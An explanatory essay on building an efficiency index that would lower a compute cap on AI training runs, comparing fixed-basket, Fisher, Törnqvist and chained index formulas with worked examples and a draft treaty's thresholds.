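# Fixed-Basket and Chained Indices for Measuring Cumulative Algorithmic Efficiency Under a Falling Compute Cap

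## How a compute cap uses an efficiency index

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. The case for a cap rests on the fact that, in recent years, more computation has been the main source of more capable models. But researchers also keep finding training methods that produce more capable models from the same computation, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year. A regulator who wanted to preserve the cap's original effect would have to lower it as methods improved, and would need an efficiency index, a single figure for how much methods have improved since the cap began. Economists face a similar problem when they measure how much prices have changed over a decade, and they know a good deal about how such measurements go wrong. No published proposal for a compute cap appears to specify a formula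 for its index, so worked numbers for this case can only be illustrative.

### Compute, loss and the efficiency multiplier

Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetical step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to improve its performance. Training loss is the error score that this process reduces. For a language model, it measures how poorly the model predicts the next fragment of text.

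A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for the way loss falls as compute grows. A common form is

L(C) = m + a · C^(−b)

where C is the training compute, m is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that depend on the algorithm. "Algorithm" here means the whole training recipe, including the design of the network and the division of compute between a larger model and more data. Turning the formula round gives the compute requirement, the FLOP that an algorithm needs to reach a target loss T:

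R = (a / (T − m))^(1/b)

The efficiency multiplier, also called the compute-equivalent gain, is the old algorithm's compute requirement divided by the new one's at the same performance. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a new algorithm that needs a third of the old one's compute, which makes the multiplier 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier more generally as a function f(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old algorithm with compute C. This function is constant when the two algorithms share the same m and b, but changes with the scale of training when b differs.

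Loss is convenient for experiments, but a regulator cares about what a model can do, so a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can replace loss in the definition. The definition also applies to gains that have little to do with algorithms in the narrow sense. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also covers improvements in data quality and training techniques. A cap has to account for all of these gains because a developer can use any of them to get more from the permitted compute.

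For some of these gains, a regulator would have to decide which training compute to count. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a multiplier of more than thirty, but only if the regulator excludes the compute used to train BERT.

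### The cap rule

Write K_0 for the cap in its first year, K_t for the cap t years later, and E_t for the efficiency index, the cumulative multiplier since the first year. The rule is

K_t = K_0 / E_t

Suppose the best model anyone could lawfully train in the first year needed all of K_0. By the definition of the multiplier, a developer in year t can match that model with K_0/E_t, so a cap at that level keeps the capability of the best lawful model constant. Ho defines "effective compute" as training compute times the efficiency gain, so the rule also keeps the largest lawful effective compute constant.

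An error in the index puts the cap off by the same factor. If the index shows half the true gain, the cap is twice as high as it should be, and developers can legally train models more capable than the legislators meant to allow. If it shows double the true gain, the cap is half as high as it should be and prohibits models that everyone had accepted in the first year.

If the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency triples every year, the cap falls to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 4.1 × 10^21 after five. After ten years, the index is 3^10 = 59,049 and the cap is about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

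### A draft treaty with a threshold and no formula

The 10^24 and 3× figures in that illustration come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Inspectors would count either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer could not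 lower the total by changing the number format.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves "a buffer against algorithmic progress". They compare the limit to DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The buffer is thin because, at 3× a year, one year of algorithmic progress would let a developer match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit.

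The 3× is Scher and colleagues' reading of historical trends: the operations needed to train an AI to a given level of capability fall by that factor each year. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×, and Forethought argues that 3× is too high for a world in which training runs stop growing.) Scher and colleagues conclude that the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, and that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only about eighteen minutes to reach the year-ten cap of 1.7 × 10^19.

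They also warn that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, or about two years' progress at once.

Their main answer is to prohibit the research that produces such gains rather than schedule a falling cap. But they concede that some progress may continue despite the ban, and several articles provide for it. A Coalition Technical Body may require tests of models trained within the limits, and the results inform whether the thresholds need revision. Its Director-General proposes changes. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Formal amendments need the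 council's consensus, and a conference of all parties reviews the treaty every three years.

The draft specifies a procedure for lowering the threshold and who may object, but not how far to lower it. At 3× a year, efficiency would grow 27-fold between two review conferences, and the Technical Body would have to use its judgement to turn test results into a new threshold that either of two rival governments could refuse. The governments could agree on a published formula for E_t in advance, but they could also dispute it because the measurements that would go into it are poor.

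### Why the index has to be assembled

In principle, a single experiment would determine E_t for any year. Researchers would train the base-year algorithm and the current one to the same performance, then divide one compute requirement by the other. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the experiment can run in two directions, measuring either how much more compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one's performance or how much less the new one needs to match the old one's. The two answers may differ, and there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much.

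The first direction soon becomes impossible. At 3× a year, a base-year algorithm would need about 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP to match what a year-ten algorithm does with 10^24. That is hundreds of times the 10^26 or so used in the largest runs to date, and the test would itself break the cap. The second direction is feasible because the base-year models already exist, and the test only has to find the smallest current run that matches them. But the base-year models become outdated as a target. In a study of this type cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019. That figure is a reasonable measure of progress in image classification, but no regulator would want to use it to set a limit on today's language models.

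Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 22,000-fold for language models from 2012 to 2023. If spread evenly, that is roughly 2.5× a year, compared with 1.7× for the image classifiers. The choice of target also matters within image classification. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reproduces a result from Erdil and Besiroglu in which the time for the compute requirement to halve differs by a factor of about ten depending on the performance level chosen.

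Most of this evidence comes from comparing models that companies happened to release, because hardly anyone retrains an old recipe. Each comparison requires a model's training compute, capability and release date. As Ho notes, companies often do not disclose training compute, and benchmarks go out of use too quickly to give a long series of capability measurements. In a typical example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around one-fifth of the training compute. This gap reflects two companies using different methods at the same time, one of which needed less compute, rather than a fivefold gain in a month. A cap depends on the lowest compute requirement anyone has achieved, and a missing or misjudged model can change that figure substantially.

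Gundlach and colleagues did retrain old recipes. They trained an LSTM, the network language researchers favoured before the transformer, alongside an early-style transformer and a modern one under comparable conditions. But their largest model had 29 million parameters, and their runs used at most about a millionth of 10^24 FLOP, so applying their results at the scale of a legal cap requires a long extrapolation. They also found that multiplying separately measured gains can overstate the total. The gains from individual improvements over the LSTM multiplied to 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×. These improvements were parts of one recipe, so the result is not evidence against multiplying yearly gains, provided that each yearly figure compares complete recipes.

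A ten-year index will therefore have to combine successive benchmarks, each covering a few years, and use only models whose compute is known.

### The price of a capability

An efficiency index works like a consumer price index, with the FLOP needed to reach a capability in place of the price of a good. A general fall in compute requirements across many capabilities corresponds to deflation, and a weighted list of performance targets corresponds to the shopping basket. If P_t is the price level in year t relative to the first year, then E_t = 1/P_t, and the cap rule becomes K_t = K_0 × P_t. The cap falls with compute requirements so that it still allows the same capability, just as governments raise some pensions in line with consumer prices so that they still buy the same goods.

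Dollar price indices for AI already exist. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured what companies charge per token, the unit of text they bill by, from January 2025 to July 2026. An index that followed each model's own price from month to month fell about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). An index that held capability constant across models fell about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89). The two differ because sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They instead release a better one at a similar price, and the first index misses that improvement.

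Zhu's rate does not estimate E_t, because it tracks the price of using a model, while the cap applies to training. The same difficulty is more acute when the index is measured in FLOP. A finished model's training compute never changes, so an index that followed each model separately would show no deflation. Every gain comes from a new model, and someone has to judge which older model it equals. Zhu found that the result is sensitive to the benchmarks used for this judgement. Dropping six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it lowered the estimated yearly fall in price by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of the three statistical treatments.

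The analogy is weaker for weights. A statistical office can use household spending data to decide how much bread and petrol to put in the basket. Nobody collects comparable data for capabilities, so the regulator must choose the weights.

With only one target and exact measurements, multiplying yearly comparisons would give the same result as comparing directly with the base year. Let R_0, R_1 and R_2 be the compute required for that target in three successive years. Then (R_0/R_1) × (R_1/R_2) = R_0/R_2, so the product of the yearly links equals the direct comparison. The two can differ when there are several targets whose compute requirements fall at different rates, and new targets replace old ones. The regulator then has to choose between comparing each year directly with the base year, on targets that grow steadily less relevant, and multiplying yearly links that use current targets but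 each have their own error.

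## Fixed baskets and their average: Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher

When compute requirements fall at different rates for different capabilities, a single efficiency figure depends on the weight given to each capability. The oldest way to combine the rates is a fixed basket. A statistician chooses a list of goods and quantities, then divides its total cost at the new prices by its total cost at the old prices. Diewert (2020), in *Basic Index Number Theory*, credits the English economist Joseph Lowe with describing the method in detail in 1823. Lowe left the choice of quantities open, and two choices later became standard. Laspeyres (1871) used the quantities bought in the base period, and Paasche (1874) used those bought in the current period.

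For a compute cap, the price p of a target is the compute needed to reach it, and the quantity q is the number of training runs that developers aim at it in a year. The product pq is then the compute that developers use on that target in a year, and the sum of pq over all targets is the compute they use on the whole basket.

Counting the runs for each target would be awkward. Under the draft treaty's approval rules, inspectors would know how many of the larger permitted runs there were. But a developer trains a language model once and then uses it for mathematics, programming and much else, so someone would have to divide that run among the targets by convention.

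### The formulas

Write p_0 and q_0 for a target's compute requirement and runs in the base year, p_1 and q_1 for the same figures in the current year, and Σ for the sum over all targets. The price indices are

Laspeyres: P_L = Σ p_1 q_0 / Σ p_0 q_0

Paasche: P_P = Σ p_1 q_1 / Σ p_0 q_1

Fisher: P_F = √(P_L × P_P)

As before, the efficiency gain is the reciprocal of the price index, so E_L = 1/P_L and likewise for the others. Both E_L and E_P turn out to be averages of the targets' separate efficiency multipliers. Let g = p_0/p_1 be a target's multiplier and s_0 = p_0 q_0 / Σ p_0 q_0 its share of all compute in the base year. Since p_1 = p_0/g,

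P_L = Σ (p_0 q_0 / g) / Σ p_0 q_0 = Σ (s_0 / g)

E_L = 1 / Σ (s_0 / g)

This is the harmonic mean of the multipliers, with base-year compute shares as weights. For Paasche, let s_1 = p_1 q_1 / Σ p_1 q_1 be the target's share in the current year. Since p_0 = g p_1,

E_P = Σ p_0 q_1 / Σ p_1 q_1 = Σ g p_1 q_1 / Σ p_1 q_1 = Σ s_1 g

This is the arithmetic mean, with current-year shares as weights. (Economics texts have it the other way round, with Laspeyres as the arithmetic mean and Paasche as the harmonic one, because they average price ratios, and a multiplier is a price ratio turned upside down.)

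A harmonic mean lies closer to the smallest numbers than an arithmetic mean does. So if each target's share of developers' compute stayed the same, the Laspeyres gain would be smaller than the Paasche gain whenever the multipliers differed.

### Which basket loosens the cap

An invented basket has two targets, each with a compute requirement of 100 units in year 0. In year 1 the requirements are 20 and 50, so the multipliers are 5 and 2. Developers aim one run at each target in year 0, then three at the first and one at the second in year 1.

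The year-0 basket, one run at each target, takes 200 units of compute in year 0 and 70 in year 1, so the Laspeyres gain is 200/70, or 2.86×. The year-1 basket would have taken 400 units in year 0 and takes 110 in year 1, so the Paasche gain is 400/110, or 3.64×. The Fisher gain is the geometric mean of the two, 3.22×.

A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.5 × 10^23 under Laspeyres, 3.1 × 10^23 under Fisher and 2.75 × 10^23 under Paasche. The Laspeyres cap is 27% higher than the Paasche cap, although two regulators who used these formulas would agree about every measurement. The order depends on where the runs go:

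| Runs in year 1 (first target, second target) | Laspeyres gain | Paasche gain | Fisher gain | Looser cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2.86× | 3.64× | 3.22× | Laspeyres |
| 1, 1 | 2.86× | 2.86× | 2.86× | Equal |
| 1, 3 | 2.86× | 2.35× | 2.59× | Paasche |

Diewert gives an exact expression for the gap. Let r = p_1/p_0 be a target's price ratio, u = q_1/q_0 the growth in its runs, and r* and u* the averages of these over all targets, weighted by base-year shares. Then

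P_P = P_L + Σ s_0 (r − r*)(u − u*) / u*

The sum is a covariance, which is negative when runs grow most where requirements fall most. In the example it is −0.15. Dividing by u* = 2 gives −0.075, which lowers the price index from 0.35 to 0.275 and raises the gain from 2.86× to 3.64×.

For households, Diewert expects the covariance to be negative, because people buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, and he expects the gap to widen as the base period recedes. Developers may behave differently. A lower compute requirement gives them a reason to aim more runs at a target, but they also lose interest in targets that have become easy and move on to harder ones. If they mostly move on, runs shift towards the targets whose requirements fell least, and Paasche gives the looser cap. Without counts of runs by target, nobody can say which tendency is stronger.

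The current-year weights also let developers influence the result. Developers who wanted a higher cap could aim more runs at the second target, whose requirement has only halved. If they changed the year-1 runs from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the Paasche cap would rise from 2.75 × 10^23 to 4.25 × 10^23 FLOP without any change in what their algorithms could do. They could not change the Laspeyres weights this way, because the base-year runs have already happened when the cap takes effect.

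### The case for averaging

Each basket is accurate for one of the two years, and neither year is obviously the better choice. Diewert concludes that a statistician who must publish one number should give the two indices equal weight. He chooses the type of average using the time-reversal test, which requires that swapping the two years turn the index into its reciprocal.

Laspeyres fails this test. In the example, its price index is 0.35 going forwards. Going backwards, the year-1 basket becomes the base-period basket, and the index is 400/110, or 3.64. The product is 1.27, so requirements appear to rise by 27% even though each has returned to its starting point.

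The arithmetic mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche price indices also fails the time reversal test, though only slightly. It is 0.3125 forwards and 3.247 backwards, and the product is 1.015 instead of 1. The geometric mean, which is Fisher's index, passes exactly. Diewert reports that it is the only symmetric average of the two indices that passes, provided that doubling both indices also doubles the average.

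The test matters in practice, even though a regulator will never need to run the cap backwards. One official might take the arithmetic mean of the two price indices and invert it, which gives a gain of 3.20×, while another might take the arithmetic mean of the two gains, which gives 3.25×. With the geometric mean, both get 3.22×, so the cap does not depend on whether the law describes falling requirements or rising efficiency.

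*Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) lists the time-reversal test among twenty-one tests that together single out Fisher's formula. Two common tests of this kind are easy to apply to a compute cap. If no compute requirement has changed, the index should be 1, however much the mix of runs has changed. If every current requirement halves, the gain should double. Laspeyres and Paasche pass both, so the objection to them is that they don't treat the two years symmetrically.

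Symmetry may not be what a cap needs. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the manual *Consumer Price Index Theory*, acknowledges that a different set of tests would favour a different formula. Diewert opens his chapter with the economist Francis Edgeworth's remark that "there are as many kinds of average as there are purposes". Diewert also notes that time reversal may matter less when the index is used for compensation, as with pensions.

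A falling cap has much the same purpose. Legislators had the base-year targets in mind, which is a reason to prefer Laspeyres, at least over a short period. Laspeyres also needs only current compute requirements, whereas Paasche and Fisher need a new count of runs every year. Diewert observes that statistical agencies usually lack current spending data, so they must publish averages like Fisher late or not at all. A late update would leave the cap too high during the delay.

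### A theory that needs a buyer

Economists also have an argument for Fisher's formula that starts from a household's choices rather than a list of tests. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, assumes that a household buys the cheapest combination of goods that gives it a certain standard of living. The true cost-of-living index is the lowest cost of that standard at the new prices divided by the lowest cost at the old ones. Nobody can observe this index directly, because it depends on what the household would have bought at prices it did not face.

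The two fixed-basket indices do set limits on the true index. At the new prices, the old basket still provides the old standard of living, but another combination of goods may now provide it for less, so the Laspeyres price index is at least as high as the true index for the old standard. By the same reasoning, the Paasche index is no higher than the true index for the new standard. The Russian economist Konüs showed in 1924 that, for some standard of living in between, the true index lies between Laspeyres and Paasche. If the two are close, an average of them must be close to that true index.

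Diewert showed that the Fisher index is "superlative", meaning that it exactly equals the true index for households whose preferences follow a particular flexible formula. A formula is flexible if it can match any smooth set of preferences in level, slope and curvature around a given point, provided that doubling every purchase doubles the household's satisfaction. The Fisher index therefore allows for households that switch between goods in many different ways, without requiring the statistician to estimate how they do it.

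The assumptions are strong even for households. *Introduction* concedes that evidence from aggregate data does not support the doubling property, and that the approach will seem "rather unrealistic" to many price statisticians. Diewert raises the objection that households may not have consistent preferences. He replies that people do buy more of a product when its price drops sharply, which a theory of substitution takes into account and a fixed basket does not.

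That reply does not work for a compute cap, because a cap limits each training run separately. If a run for one target needs only 20 units, the developer cannot transfer the unused allowance to a run that needs 50. A developer that divided a total compute budget among several targets would come closest to the household in the theory. It would resemble the cost-minimising firm in *Input-price index*, a set of online notes on price measurement. The notes show that Laspeyres overstates the rise in such a firm's costs because the firm can switch to cheaper inputs. The regulator is also trying to hold dangerous capability constant, and has no interest in what would satisfy developers at the least cost.

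In the two-target example, suppose the year-0 cap is 100 units, just enough for either target. The year-1 cap is 35 units under Laspeyres, 31 under Fisher and 27.5 under Paasche. All three caps leave more than enough compute for the first target, which now needs 20, and too little for the second, which needs 50. To keep both year-0 capabilities lawful, the regulator would have to divide by the smaller multiplier and set the cap at 50. To stop developers from surpassing either one, it would have to divide by the larger multiplier and set the cap at 20. Any average of the multipliers lies between the two, so the weights determine how much excess capability the regulator accepts in one area in return for prohibiting a year-0 capability in another.

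The superlative result is therefore no special reason to use Fisher's formula for a cap. The time-reversal argument still holds, because it assumes nothing about buyers. *The economic approach*, from the same online notes, describes the method of tests as a purely mathematical exercise with almost no economic content. The tests carry over so easily to training compute because they have so little economic content, but for the same reason a regulator cannot use them to decide which capability to hold constant.

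### Törnqvist, a close alternative

The Törnqvist index, which the US chained consumer price index uses, is a weighted geometric mean. For the efficiency gain it is

ln E_T = Σ ½(s_0 + s_1) ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Diewert and Shimizu describe a justification by the economist Henri Theil that requires no cost-minimising buyer. Theil imagined drawing a dollar at random from all spending in the base year and recording the logarithm of the price change for whatever that dollar bought. Theil then repeated the draw for the current year and gave the two results equal weight. For a cap, the draw would pick one FLOP at random from all the compute that developers spent on the basket, and record the multiplier of the target it went towards.

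In the two-target example, the first target has half the compute in year 0 and 60/110 of it in year 1, so its average share is 52.3%. The second target's average share is 47.7%. The Törnqvist gain is 5^0.523 × 2^0.477, or 3.23×, compared with 3.22× for Fisher. The two caps would differ by about 0.2%, far less than the likely error in measuring any compute requirement.

*Introduction* warns that the agreement between the Fisher and Törnqvist indices can fail when prices are missing or when prices and quantities fluctuate severely. Compute requirements that fall to a third every year change far more than most consumer prices. Suppose that the first requirement had fallen from 100 to 0.1 and the second from 100 to 10, with the same change in runs. The Fisher gain would then be 27.7× and the Törnqvist gain 33.8×, a difference of 22%. The choice between them matters little for one ordinary year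 but can matter a good deal in a direct comparison across many years.

### One basket for ten years

The simplest long-run index would keep the base-year basket and compare every later year directly with year 0. Such an index becomes less representative over time, even if the regulator can measure every requirement perfectly. Suppose two targets have equal shares of base-year compute, and one target's requirement falls 4× a year while the other's falls 2×. The Laspeyres gain in the first year is 2.67×. After ten years the first requirement has fallen about a million-fold and the second 1,024-fold, but the Laspeyres gain is only 2,046×, equivalent to 2.14× a year.

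This is because the harmonic mean depends on how much compute the basket still needs, and by year ten nearly all of that compute is for the slower target. If both targets needed 10^24 FLOP in year 0, and the cap started there, the year-ten cap would be about 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP, more than 500 times what a developer would then need for the faster target. A regulator who cared about the faster target would be relying on an index that barely responds to it.

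The targets also become outdated. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, note that computers took fifteen years to match people on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), seven years on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and nine months on GLUE (a set of language tests).

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, lasted little longer. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but this cannot plausibly account for much of the rise. If a regulator had set a target of 50% on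 Tier 4 in July 2025, no model would have met it, and fourteen months later the best model would have far exceeded it.

Even after Tier 4 is saturated, a regulator could keep measuring efficiency by paying researchers to find the smallest run that solves half of it. But developers would have stopped working on that target, and Tier 4 would no longer measure the capabilities that worried legislators.

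### Forty-four times less compute for AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown in effect used a one-item basket, matching AlexNet's accuracy, and held it fixed across seven years of progress. When they retrained AlexNet, its top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet test photographs. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and measured the compute each used to reach that accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data.

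GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet (2017) 21 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less. A basket with a single item needs no weights, so Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher all give 44×. A cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2012 would have fallen to 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by 2019.

Even this simple index depended on small experimental choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the data and gained another 0.3 points over the rest. If its creators had stopped at 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a gain of 30×, and the 2019 cap would have been almost 50% higher. Hernandez and Brown also changed the learning rate, which controls how far the network adjusts its parameters at each step, to fall smoothly instead of in sudden drops. This often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by two to four times without meaningfully changing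 their final accuracy.

Efficiency rose at different rates on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the transformer matched an earlier system three years later with 61 times less compute, a gain of 3.9× a year, compared with 1.7× a year for the AlexNet task. Compute for a given level of play in Go fell eightfold in about a year, although Hernandez and Brown caution that this was largely the work of one research group. An index that gave translation and the AlexNet task equal shares of base-year compute would show a Laspeyres gain of 2.4× in the first year, but a regulator could get anything from 1.7× to 3.9× by changing the shares.

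Published summaries also need checking. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, lists the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 network, as 17 units for ResNet-50 itself and 0.75 for EfficientNet. That is a 23-fold reduction, but the same table row lists it as 10-fold.

### How the threshold changes the gain

Hernandez and Brown worried that their rate might depend on the accuracy level they had chosen. They checked ResNet-50's higher accuracy and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 17 months, compared with 16 months for AlexNet's level. The similar rates are reassuring, but they cover only two accuracy levels.

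Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to a dataset of more than a hundred published image classifiers and used it to estimate the halving time at five levels. Their measure of accuracy is stricter, since only the model's first guess counts, and AlexNet scores about 63% on it. The last column below converts their halving times into yearly gains:

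| Accuracy threshold | Time for the compute requirement to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 246,000× |

The choice of threshold makes only a modest difference up to 80%, which fits Hernandez and Brown's two similar results. Even so, the difference between 2.9× and 3.5× a year compounds to more than fivefold over ten years. At 88%, the figure is useless for setting a cap. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that early models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match today's best.

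In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, predicted accuracy is the product of two numbers below 1, one of which rises with compute and the other with data. With their central estimates, the data term for a 2012 recipe and AlexNet's 1.28 million training images is about 0.86, so no amount of added compute would take that recipe past 86% accuracy. The exact ceiling is uncertain, since they warn that the equations may fail far outside the range of their data. The general problem is less doubtful, because a compute cap concerns the most capable models, which old recipes are least likely to match.

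Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred estimate avoids an arbitrary threshold by fitting one rate to all the classifiers at once. It implies that better algorithms double the value of a given amount of compute every nine months, with a 95% interval from about four to twenty-five months. Epoch AI points out that the interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. For a cap, the interval means a yearly gain of anywhere from 1.4× to 10×. The method therefore has a wide margin of error, and it also assumes a constant rate of progress, because they had too little data to estimate each year separately.

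### Capabilities with no base-year price

The 88% row is an example of a missing item. If the new target is a loss at or below m, the floor in the old recipe's scaling law, the old recipe cannot reach it with any amount of compute, so p_0 does not exist.

Laspeyres leaves the target out because nobody trained a model for it in the base year, so q_0 is zero. Paasche includes it because q_1 is positive, and therefore requires a value for p_0. If p_0 is infinite, the Paasche gain is also infinite and the cap falls to zero. Fisher fails in the same way because the Paasche gain is one of its factors. Törnqvist also requires the missing p_0.

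Economists fill such gaps with a reservation price, which Diewert defines as an imputed price just high enough that consumers would not buy the product. A regulator could infer that the new target's year-0 requirement was above the cap because no lawful run reached it that year, but this gives only a minimum. Suppose the cap in the two-target example was 100 units, and a third target appears in year 1 with a requirement of 40 units and one run. If the regulator imputes a year-0 requirement of 100 units, the Fisher gain is 3.09×. The gain rises to 5.16× if it imputes 1,000 units and 14.1× if it imputes 10,000. The Laspeyres gain is 2.86× in every case.

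Ignoring the new target is no safer. The Laspeyres cap in year 1 is 35 units, which excludes the new target only because it needs 40. If it needed 30, a developer could lawfully reach a capability that no one could reach in year 0, and the index would not have changed.

The omitted gains may be large. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. They think new capabilities might account for a further hundredfold gain or more over the period they studied, and that 44× may greatly understate progress even in image classification. These are reasoned guesses, since nobody ran the old methods at that scale. They recommend using scaling laws to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed, which works only when the old method can reach the target with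 a finite amount of compute.

Statistical agencies have a milder version of the same problem. Diewert and Shimizu describe how statisticians lack matching prices for two periods when new goods replace old ones. Diewert says that a substantial fraction of products vanish every month, so comparisons with a distant base period soon run out of goods. Agencies therefore update the previous month's index with price changes since that month, for which they have far more matching goods. A regulator who compared adjacent years would need each target's requirement in only two consecutive years, and could add a new target as soon as two generations of algorithms had reached it.

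## Chaining and chain drift

A chained index compares each year only with the year before it and multiplies the results. If E(s, t) is the efficiency gain from year s to year t under some formula, the chained gain over ten years is

E(0, 1) × E(1, 2) × … × E(9, 10)

Each factor is a link, which can be calculated with any formula that compares two years. For instance, a chained Laspeyres index weights each link by the runs from the earlier of its two years. A direct comparison applies the formula once, to years 0 and 10, without using data from the years between.

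Diewert (1993), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*, traces chaining to Julius Lehr in 1885 and Alfred Marshall in 1887. Both wanted to handle goods that did not exist in the base year. Marshall observed that a new good usually arrives at a scarcity price and then becomes cheaper, and that an index with yearly links can include each step of that fall. Chaining also removes the need to impute a year-0 requirement for a capability that no lawful run could reach in year 0, such as the third target, which needed 40 units in year 1. The index leaves that target out of the first link and includes it in the second, because researchers measured it in both years that link compares.

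Diewert points out that Marshall's method does not capture quite all of the benefit of a new good, because it ignores the good in the period when it first appears. A chained index for a compute cap therefore omits the first gain on every new target, such as the fall from "out of reach" to 40 units, so it probably understates progress and leaves the cap too high.

Chaining also keeps the weights current. Irving Fisher, who named the chain system in 1911, thought that using a common base year was like comparing two men's heights by measuring each from the floor instead of standing them back to back. Current weights matter a great deal when requirements fall at different rates. Suppose again that one target's requirement falls 4× a year and another's 2×, and that developers divide their compute equally between the two each year. Over ten years, the direct Laspeyres gain is 2,046× and the direct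 Paasche gain is 524,800×, a ratio of about 256. The chained gains are 18,184× and 59,049×, a ratio of 3.2. The Fisher gain is 32,768×, whether direct or chained. Diewert considers the smaller gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche gains the main advantage of the chain system.

### Transitivity and Walsh's test

The choice between chained and direct comparisons would not matter if the links always multiplied to the direct result:

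E(0, 1) × E(1, 2) = E(0, 2)

Economists call this property transitivity, and the test for it the circularity test. Correa Moylan Walsh, another American economist, proposed a useful variant in 1901, also known as the unity test. It follows the chain to year T and adds one more link, back to the data of year 0:

E(0, 1) × E(1, 2) × … × E(T − 1, T) × E(T, 0) = 1

Walsh invented prices and quantities for five periods and added a sixth identical to the first. Since prices and quantities return to their starting values, the product of the period-to-period indices should be 1. Walsh judged formulas by how close their products came to 1.

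Very few formulas are transitive for all possible data. Diewert reports a proof from 1979 by Funke, Hacker and Voeller that, given a few other basic tests, the only candidate is a geometric mean with constant weights. In terms of efficiency,

ln E = Σ α ln g

where g is a target's multiplier and α is a weight that never changes. Diewert thinks such an index unsuitable for consumer prices when spending data exist, because its weights ignore how much people buy of each good. That objection has less force for a compute cap, where someone has to choose the weights anyway. But the guarantee lasts only as long as the list of targets. When a target retires and another replaces it, the weights have to change.

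### The two-target example in year 2

In year 1 of the two-target example, the requirements fell from 100 units each to 20 and 50, and the runs went from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Suppose that in year 2 both requirements fall to 10 units and the runs return to one each. Each target then needs a tenth of its original compute, so every direct formula gives 10×.

The chained Laspeyres gain is 7.86× and the chained Paasche gain is 12.73×. Their differences from 10× are chain drift. The Laspeyres gain is the product of a first link of 2.86× and a second link of 2.75×. The second link uses the year-1 runs, which would have taken 110 units in year 1 and take 40 in year 2. The Paasche gain is the product of links of 3.64× and 3.50×.

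| Formula | Runs in year 2 | First link | Second link | Chained gain | Walsh's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1, 1 | 2.86× | 2.75× | 7.86× | 0.786 |
| Paasche | 1, 1 | 3.64× | 3.50× | 12.73× | 1.273 |
| Fisher | 1, 1 | 3.22× | 3.10× | 10.00× | 1.000 |
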